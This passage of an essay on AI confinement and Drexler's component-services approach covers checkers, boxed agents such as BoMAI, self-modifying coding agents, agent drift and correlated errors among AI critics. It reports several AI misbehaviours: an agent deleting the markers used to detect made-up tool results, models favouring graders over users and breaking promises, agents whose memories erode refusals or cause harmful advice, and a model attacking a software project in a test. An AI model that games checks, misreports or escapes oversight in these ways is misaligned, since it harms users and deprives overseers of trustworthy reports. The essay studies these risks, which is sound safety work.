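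It isn't obvious whether the tiling problem makes confinement harder. An agent that can't trust its successors might not modify itself, which would help the staff, or it might do so without a guarantee that it can trust the result. The staff also face a tiling problem, because they must decide whether to trust a program that can outthink the one they tested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes building a successor more intelligent than its maker as a harder version of the problem. Developers who replace a component with a more capable one face it too, but they can keep the old version and compare the two before anything depends on the new one.

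### Why no perfect checker can exist

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. Such a checker would solve much of the confinement problem, because the staff could run it on the agent and on every proposed rewrite.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's work from the 1930s on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called Halt could always give the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite of what Halt predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. Halt would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

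The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm, that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Running *T* on an isolated computer harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It first runs *T* on *I*, and then does something that certainly harms people.
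4. If *T* stops, HaltHarm reaches its second instruction and people come to harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and nobody does.
5. Run Harm on HaltHarm. It must answer "yes" if *T* stops and "no" if *T* runs forever.
6. Harm has therefore solved the halting problem for *T* and *I*, which could be any program and any input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

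These steps don't depend on superintelligence, and HaltHarm could be a very unintelligent program. To extend the argument from harm to confinement, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Deciding whether to let it act would then require a checker that works for all programs.

The theorem also allows approximate checkers, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, though they conclude that even the best would have some small rate of error. But the staff can choose which errors to accept. A checker that rejects every program it can't show to be harmless will reject some harmless ones, but it need never approve a harmful one. A false alarm wastes some work, while a missed danger might do far more harm, so such a checker is a good choice as long as it approves enough programs to be useful.

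*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

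Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as train-scheduling software, but thought that a machine for solving problems like epidemics and poverty could not work under such restrictions. CSER answered that developers could design even a very capable AI system not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what they work on.

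One of the paper's examples now supports the reply. To show how hard prediction is in practice, the paper uses busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When the paper came out, there were about 40 programs with only five internal states that people believed would run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, after persistent work, an online collaboration settled the last five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

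Similar impossibility arguments still appear. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Turing's result with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will be unpredictable in some respects. That may be true, but the staff only need to establish a few properties that matter for safety, not predict everything the agent does. CSER accepts that even establishing those properties may be very difficult, since a complex program can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

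### Programs built to be checked

The best-known example of a program built this way is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the central part that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof, about 200,000 lines long, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. Drexler cites seL4 as evidence that practical operating systems can already offer "mathematically provable, hence unhackable" security guarantees.

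"Unhackable" is a little too strong. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described. Later proofs that programs can't pass information to each other without permission leave out timing signals, so they don't cover some of the covert channels that worried Lampson in 1973. Even a perfect kernel can't control what people do after reading the screen. But it does close many routes at once, whether the program running on it is a clumsy translator or a superintelligent adversary.

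In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI. They suggest that developers start with a few operations proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that the whole system has it too. The property they care most about is that the system always stops.

A basic neural network already has this property, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. If its input has *L* bits, people could in principle check its output against a rule for all 2ᴸ inputs. In practice this is hopeless even for small inputs. A black-and-white picture of only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

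Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the outputs. A second program, the judge, checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. The staff could easily write a judge that rejects fuel valves above a certain weight, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful design.

Running a system in a loop can remove the guarantee that it will stop. A language model stops after each answer, but a program that keeps calling it until the work looks finished may never stop. Developers can restore the guarantee with a counter that ends the work after a fixed number of steps. They can also add a time penalty to the system's goal, much like the penalties in Drexler's section 8, that grows until it exceeds any possible reward for continuing. But the penalty works only if the system actually pursues this goal,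 whereas the counter stops it regardless. Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned. People can in principle determine whether it is, but doing so may take impossibly long.

The theorem about harm therefore distinguishes arbitrary programs from restricted ones, not agents from component systems. An agent with frozen code, a step limit and an output filter could belong to the restricted group. A collection of services might not, because if it writes and runs whatever software its customers request, it can run any program. A system of bounded parts can also easily run forever, as the proposer and critic did when they kept sending each other work.

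Even self-modification can be restricted. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Everitt and colleagues use as an example, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. The staff could instead require a proof that the change is harmless, and have a fixed, verified checker reject any rewrite without one. They would need a precise definition of harm, and the agent might improve very slowly, but the theorem doesn't rule out this arrangement.

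The effort that proofs require is a better argument for Drexler's side. Like a contract between components, a proof about a self-modifying agent may need replacing after every rewrite, and seL4 shows how long a proof can be even for a small program. Automated theorem provers reduce this effort for both kinds of system, so they may reduce the difference between them without eliminating it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks all such methods fall short. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that people can hope at best for "Safer AI". He doesn't think partial safety is enough when human survival is at stake. But a standard of perfect safety can't show which of Drexler's two problems is harder, because a large component system would probably fail it too.

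Yampolskiy treats the self-improving superintelligence as the worst case, and expects people to get only one chance at it but possibly several at easier cases. One easy case is a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can verify from its source code. This suggests that people could control the individual parts of a system made of fixed, narrow components. The whole system may be harder to control, since he also writes that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. But he means several superintelligences, so the remark is only partly relevant to a collection of specialised components.

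### Removing the motive

The box would not have to be as secure if the agent's goals didn't depend on what happened outside it. Cohen and colleagues designed a theoretical agent, BoMAI, with this in mind. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. Each episode also has a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions only to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode.

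By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, all the rewards it cares about are final. In the earlier example, even a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the switch-off was worth taking because many days of reward would follow. BoMAI cares about no reward after the episode ends, so even a certain way of gaining power outside would be worth nothing to it. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence. The usual incentives remain inside the room, where the operator also is.

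BoMAI must also believe that the outside world can't affect its rewards. It starts out knowing very little and learns by comparing many possible models of the world. In one model, the reward might be the operator's decision. In another, it might be whatever number the computer finally stores, which later events could change. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both models fit the evidence perfectly, but only the second gives the agent an incentive to influence what happens after the door opens.

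Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring models that need little memory during an episode. They multiply a model's initial probability by *β*, a number between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory it needs. If *β* is one half, a model that needs ten extra units starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory, so BoMAI should favour one that tracks only the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on a harmless model as close to 1 as they like by making *β* small enough.

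The proof assumes that accurate but dangerous models need more memory. The evidence for this is thin: among the better programs on a public leaderboard for game-playing AI, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory. The proof's conclusion is also only "eventually" true, so the box has to hold until the agent has learned enough, and nobody knows how long that would take. Finally, no real computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

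BoMAI can still give bad answers. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it has no incentive to be correct where the operator can't tell the difference. If it designed a Jupiter probe, its reward would depend on what the staff thought of the drawings, years before the flight. The proposing components in Drexler's system had the same incentive. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, because people who discover a bad answer can adjust the system and try again. That seems right if a valve fails on a test bench, but less so if millions of people take a medicine before anyone notices a problem.

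BoMAI is a single, very general agent, and most of its safety comes from having a bounded task, as Drexler's services also do. This suggests that the bounds on a task matter more than the number of components. But the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm, so it doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite the rule about episodes, which is the kind in Drexler's comparison.

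### Intelligence outside the box

Drexler doubts that anyone will face the confinement problem in its classic form, with an AI inside a box and only humans outside, which he calls "an idealization" in section 33 of his report. He expects advanced AI to come from research spread across many organisations and machines, so there should always be more AI capability outside any box than in it. Because an AI architecture is software that people can train and run many times, anyone who can build one dangerous system can usually build others of similar ability, give them different training and jobs, and use them to monitor it.

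In section 31, Drexler points out that what Bostrom calls a superpower, such as an overwhelming ability to plan or to break into computers, is relative. An agent has one only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of everyone else, so at most one agent can have any particular superpower. An agent that would easily defeat today's engineers might have no such advantage over engineers with equally good AI systems, which weakens the claim that superintelligence would give an agent the means to escape.

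But a confined agent only has to get past its own guards, not outdo the whole world. A laboratory that has just trained the most capable model may have nothing equally capable to guard it except copies of the same model, and Drexler's own conditions for collusion count against using copies. The staff could wait for other systems to catch up, if their competitors gave them time.

Drexler doesn't think leaving AI systems unconfined makes people safe, because the ability to build many different systems includes the ability to build some that are "radically unsafe". If most AI systems operate outside confinement, his phrase "confine or control" mostly means control. Even the most secure confinement protects people only from agents whose developers decide to use it.

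## Whether AI components stay stable and within their tasks

Drexler's side of the comparison assumes that components don't change during use and do nothing beyond their tasks. A thermostat or a tax program easily meets both conditions, but systems built on large language models may not, because much of their behaviour depends on things other than the trained network, and training can teach a network more than its developers intended.

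### What can change after the tests

Suppose the Jupiter staff use a language model to criticise valve designs. They test it in January and freeze its weights. It may still behave differently by June, because at least five things can change in a deployed AI system.

| What can change | How it could happen to the critic | Do frozen weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It keeps training on the objections that the staff accepted | Yes |
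| Stored memory | It saves notes on past designs and reads them before each job | No |
| Instructions | Somebody edits the prompt that describes its job | No |
| Tools | It gets a new materials database, or writes a script and keeps it | No |
| The next version | The supplier retrains the model and replaces the old one | Only until the replacement |

A frozen model is stable, as Drexler says, but the staff rely on the whole critic, including any notes it keeps. Resetting the critic after each design means every job starts from the state they tested, but if they let it keep notes, its state depends on its history. Suppose each job leaves one of ten possible notes in memory. After twenty jobs there are 10²⁰ possible memories, and the staff have tested only the empty one. Most of those memories probably make no difference to safety, but the staff don't know which ones do.

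### Learning with fixed weights

Rohin Shah raised a related objection in the 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He argued that Drexler's separation of learning from use misses the systems people mostly worry about, which learn or plan while in use. A system can do this if developers keep training it, or if its training has taught it how to learn. Even an ordinary trained system might do its own planning if it can write to an external memory.

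Fixed weights don't rule this out, just as a chess program with fixed code still works out a new plan in every position. Language models also pick up patterns from the text they are given. A critic that sees the staff's replies to its last ten objections could learn, within a single session, which objections they tend to ignore.

Resetting the critic erases what it learned in this way, so the objection doesn't defeat Drexler's proposal. It does make the length of a job more important. A critic has little to learn from in a ten-minute job, but developers now give models jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

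### A frozen model in a changing program

One experiment gives some idea of how much can change around a frozen model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests each change, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof before each rewrite.

The first agent consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reviews the record of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions go on to a longer test. Every working version joins the archive, even a weak one, because a later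 improvement might build on it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. The score on another benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had given itself more precise editing tools, and it had begun to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

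The researchers then put a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the original program and the evolved one. The original solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The model's weights were identical in both, so the changes to the surrounding code alone roughly tripled the score. Testing the frozen model only with its original tools would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

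In other respects the experiment looks like the development process Drexler recommends. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Each version ran in an isolated environment with a time limit, and the archive recorded every change, so people could review the changes or go back to an earlier version.

But the tests measured only programming. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, though they warned that changes selected only for a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities or amplify misalignment over many generations. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, described a side experiment meant to stop agents from making up the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a high score by removing the markers researchers used to detect made-up results.

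Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a job. Live-SWE-Agent is further from Drexler's stable component than the Darwin Gödel Machine is, because there is no pause for anyone to test a new version before it is used.

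### Drift in memory, tools and workflows

Agents that improve themselves can also become less safe without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps the agent follows to produce an answer).

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before the three rounds to 54.4 per cent when it had access to these notes, even though the model's weights had not changed. The success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

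Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed about equally safe until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. Some time after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models did whatever had earned good ratings in those memories, even when it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent gave reassurance and breathing advice to a user who had been shot. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely. Because the researchers chose the memories, the result measures how easily misleading memories can lead a model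 astray, but gives little evidence of how often real memories are misleading.

The workflow experiment comes closest to an emergent failure. Over 20 rounds, an automatic optimiser improved how a system solved harmless coding problems. The resulting system used a seemingly safe method, generating three answers and choosing the best, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to choose more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

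A rough calculation suggests that this could account for nearly the whole drop, even if the model refuses as often as before on each attempt. If the three attempts are independent and the selector always picks a real answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens about 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³).

Tools can cause the same kind of trouble as the copied valve. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of a pair, for example, an agent might write and save a tool to unpack a compressed file. In the second, it would use the tool on a file that an attacker could have built to overwrite something outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average.

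Changes to the weights affected safety more gradually. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had created became steadily less safe over 200 steps, and this kind of decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Staff can manage a gradual decline more easily than a sudden change, because regular tests can reveal the trend.

Simple countermeasures helped somewhat. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Warning one model to check downloaded software for hidden malicious code raised its refusal rate from about 7 to 69 per cent.

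These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and most measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only part of keeping to a task. Within these limits, they support Drexler's preference for fixed components, because the agents mostly behaved better before they had learned anything during use. They also give some reason to doubt that developers will share that preference, since the same memories and tools make agents more useful.

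### Narrow training with broad effects

A component that never changes can still do things outside its task. Drexler expected components to stay within their tasks mainly because he thought strong optimisation removes whatever a bounded task doesn't need. But developers today usually start from a general model and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and the model keeps most of its other abilities.

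In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. It gave such answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

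Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, although it occurs within a single model, not among interacting components. The model probably learned what sort of character would secretly write insecure code, and then played that character elsewhere. A control experiment supports this explanation: when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the resulting model showed no such change. OpenAI researchers later found patterns inside misaligned models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and reversed the effect with a few hundred good examples.

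The effect has limits, since most answers remained normal even on the selected questions. It also came from a deliberately chosen set of bad examples, as Shao and colleagues point out, and a developer could check the data for examples like these. The developer would have a harder time noticing that a valve critic's training data came from engineers who approved designs they knew to be weak.

Even with good data, a system may learn a different task from the one its developers intended. In a well-known experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right, because that was where the coin had been during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale by training agents on more than 100 task sequences and observing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Features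 that stood out in the environments largely determined how the agents' behaviour carried over.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, rewards come from a grader, which is often another program, such as a set of tests for code. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that a system trained this way need not want rewards, because rewards only adjust its parameters. For example, training a system to win a game doesn't by itself train it to want to play.

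That is true in principle, but a capable model could still learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does what its developers want.

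The two motives are hard to tell apart because a model that wants to do its task and one that wants to please a reliable grader act the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believe. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain programming style, *f*, while users prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming work and compared how often they used *f*:

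gap = (rate of *f* when graders prefer it) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers put the information into training documents because a capable model might realise it was being tested if the prompt stated the preference. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target in each case.

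They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. When the documents set users, company leaders and a fictional European law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

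In a test of honesty, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading documents stating that the grader rewards completed tasks, and 9 per cent after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version's rate before reading any documents was close to 87 per cent, so the documents mostly made it more honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty.

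A model like that is easy to steer while it thinks someone is grading it, which makes tests less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposer in the probe project makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 graded tests. That would normally suggest a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. But the proposer cuts corners in 10 per cent of the jobs it believes nobody will check. If those are about 1 in 20 of its jobs, its true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

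Højmark and colleagues mention signs of similar reasoning in newer models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The researchers also found that training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on programming tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

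These results come from programming tests and, for o3, from versions without safety training, so they don't show how released models behave in general. Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to have this effect on every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model, and perhaps on how capable the model already is.

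### Why varied training may matter

One possible explanation is varied training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

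A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy succeeds makes that strategy 1 per cent more common. One strategy is a habit that succeeds in only one environment. Another is to work out what the grader rewards, which succeeds in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer.

| Environments | Growth of the habit | Growth of grader-pleasing | Which is more common afterwards? |
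|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 times | 21,000 times | The habit, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times | 21,000 times | The habit, by about 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times | 21,000 times | Grader-pleasing, by about 8 to 1 |

The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using its own toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, no matter how rare it is at the start.

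But doing what the developers intended also works in every environment, as long as the graders reward it. Varied training then reinforces both this behaviour and reward-seeking at the same rate. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where a grader rewards something the developers didn't want, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Better graders should therefore reduce the danger even if training remains varied.

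If the prediction is right, the specialised services that Drexler described in 2019 should be more likely than general models to stay within their tasks. A network trained only to design fuel valves may need only habits specific to valves. A general model fine-tuned for the same job has already been trained in many environments and may have kept a tendency to please graders. Betley's results suggest that further narrow training won't necessarily confine its behaviour to valves.

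Developers can influence what a model carries over from training to new situations. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt openly permits a behaviour such as cheating on a test. The model can then treat the cheating as following instructions, much like the model that wrote insecure code for a class. Højmark and colleagues note that the method helps only partly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions the method as one reason it is "far from certain" that AI systems will develop motives of this kind. Reinforcement learning can also reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, and improvements in those traits can carry over just as faults do.

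Models can also improve from one version to the next. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer models, they did so less often. The evidence so far fits Drexler's view that developers can counter such tendencies by changing how they train and build models. But if he is right, a component's safety depends on choices that its users may know little about.

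### Which choices make a component stable

In the probe project, the simulator probably comes closest to Drexler's definition. It calculates pressures and temperatures, keeps no notes, and has few abilities beyond its task. The staff can learn most of what they need to know about it by testing its accuracy.

To keep a language-model critic stable, the staff would have to use a fixed version of the model, prevent anyone from changing its prompt or tools without new tests, and clear its memory after each design. A critic that runs on whatever model the supplier currently offers and keeps notes from six months of work doesn't meet the definition of stable, even if its weights were frozen the whole time.

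The staff could keep some of what the critic learns. The critic could submit its notes and scripts to a queue for developers to review, and they could test the critic with the new material and release the result once a month. Learning in use would then become part of development, where Drexler wants it. The tests would have to cover safety as well as skill, unlike those for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the critic would be up to a month behind a rival that learned continuously. The staff would also have to test the whole arrangement after each release, since a harmless-looking change in workflow removed most of the refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

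Keeping the critic within its task is harder to guarantee. The staff can limit what it can do, for example by letting it read drawings and list objections but not run programs or send messages. Those limits hold whatever its motives are, but they don't ensure that its objections are honest. That depends partly on how the supplier trained and graded the model. The staff could train their own small critic only on valve designs and would then know its whole history, but it might miss faults that a general model would catch.

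## Whether failures among AI agents stay accidental

The staff could add more critics to catch what one misses, and much of Drexler's case depends on such checks. These checks work only if the critics miss different faults and don't collude against the staff. His comparison also assumes that a component system fails by accident, as it did with the copied valve, while a confined agent may be an adversary. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions on groups of AI agents.

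### How teams of agents usually fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular systems in which several language models share a job such as writing software. Six experts helped analyse the agents' work, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds. The full dataset covers 1,642 runs.

Some failures came from the design of the system, as when an agent lost the conversation history or repeated steps it had already finished. Others came from poor communication between agents. In one run, an agent had the required username format but never passed it to the agent that kept trying to log in. The rest came from inadequate checking. One system wrote a chess program, and its reviewer checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. These are organisational mistakes, and they don't require any agent to have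 aims of its own.

The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, but similar failures appear in later work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that made forecasts together. In one case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents late in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found any real evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing such systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. AI judges that examined the same failed runs also disagreed about what had gone wrong.

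The distinction between accident and opposition is less clear when agents belong to different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep information private and act for separate owners. Among such agents, the same act can carry out one owner's wishes and be a failure to another. For example, a supplier's agent that hides a valve's test record from the probe staff may be doing exactly what the supplier wants.

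### What the arrangement changes

Some arrangements of agents catch mistakes better than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The study tested 260 combinations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total computing budget.

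| Arrangement | Who checks the work | Average success | Estimated growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent itself | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | Nobody; a program joins their answers together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Debating agents | The other agents | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | The coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus debate | Both | 45.2% | 5.1 |

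The figure of 17.2 is a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. They failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of only about 1.2. The growth of errors also didn't significantly predict success by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangement. The results still support having somebody check the work, but much less strongly than the last column suggests.

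The type of task mattered more. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because separate agents could look into filings, news and operations at the same time. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator lowered success from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. Agents used their budget to tell one another things that a single agent could see directly. This fits the earlier point that a valve is easier to separate from the rest of a project than a theory is.

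As models improve, there may be less reason to use teams of agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce success once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The most capable models in the study were of GPT-5's generation, and newer ones pass that threshold on many of the same tasks. But developers also give newer models harder work, which lowers a single agent's success rate again. The threshold is also about how much work gets done, not safety, so the staff might still want separate critics for safety even if they slowed the project.

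### Three critics with one blind spot

Suppose each of three critics misses 10 per cent of bad designs. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of bad designs have a weakness that none of the critics knows about. Each critic misses all of these and about 5.3 per cent of the rest, which still makes 10 per cent in total. The share that all three miss is then

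0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

That is 50 times as many as before, and adding a fourth critic would make almost no difference. Testing the critics one at a time gives 10 per cent in both cases. The staff can see the problem only by comparing which designs each critic misses.

A shared blind spot can also get worse with use. In this example, about 99.7 per cent of the bad designs that all three critics approve have the weakness they can't detect. A proposer that learns from approved designs could come to specialise in ones with that weakness, much as an adversary would, without any wish to deceive the critics.

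### Programs written apart

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that separate teams would make independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions written this way fail independently.

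The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests, checking 241 results per test against a program they trusted.

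Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight versions failed. The students had never copied from one another, but they had found the same parts of the problem hard, as their answers to a questionnaire confirmed.

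Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally rejected only the assumption of independence, and had advised engineers to use the method "with care" rather than abandon it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models and five coding tools with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

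Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different languages.

Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst program had failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made and left those that several shared. Drexler is therefore right that extra checkers improve safety, but the staff can't calculate the improvement by multiplying the critics' individual error rates.

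### How alike language models are

Language models share much of their training text, and companies train them in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among the wrong answers would match one time in three.

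Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. So were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Better critics will make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

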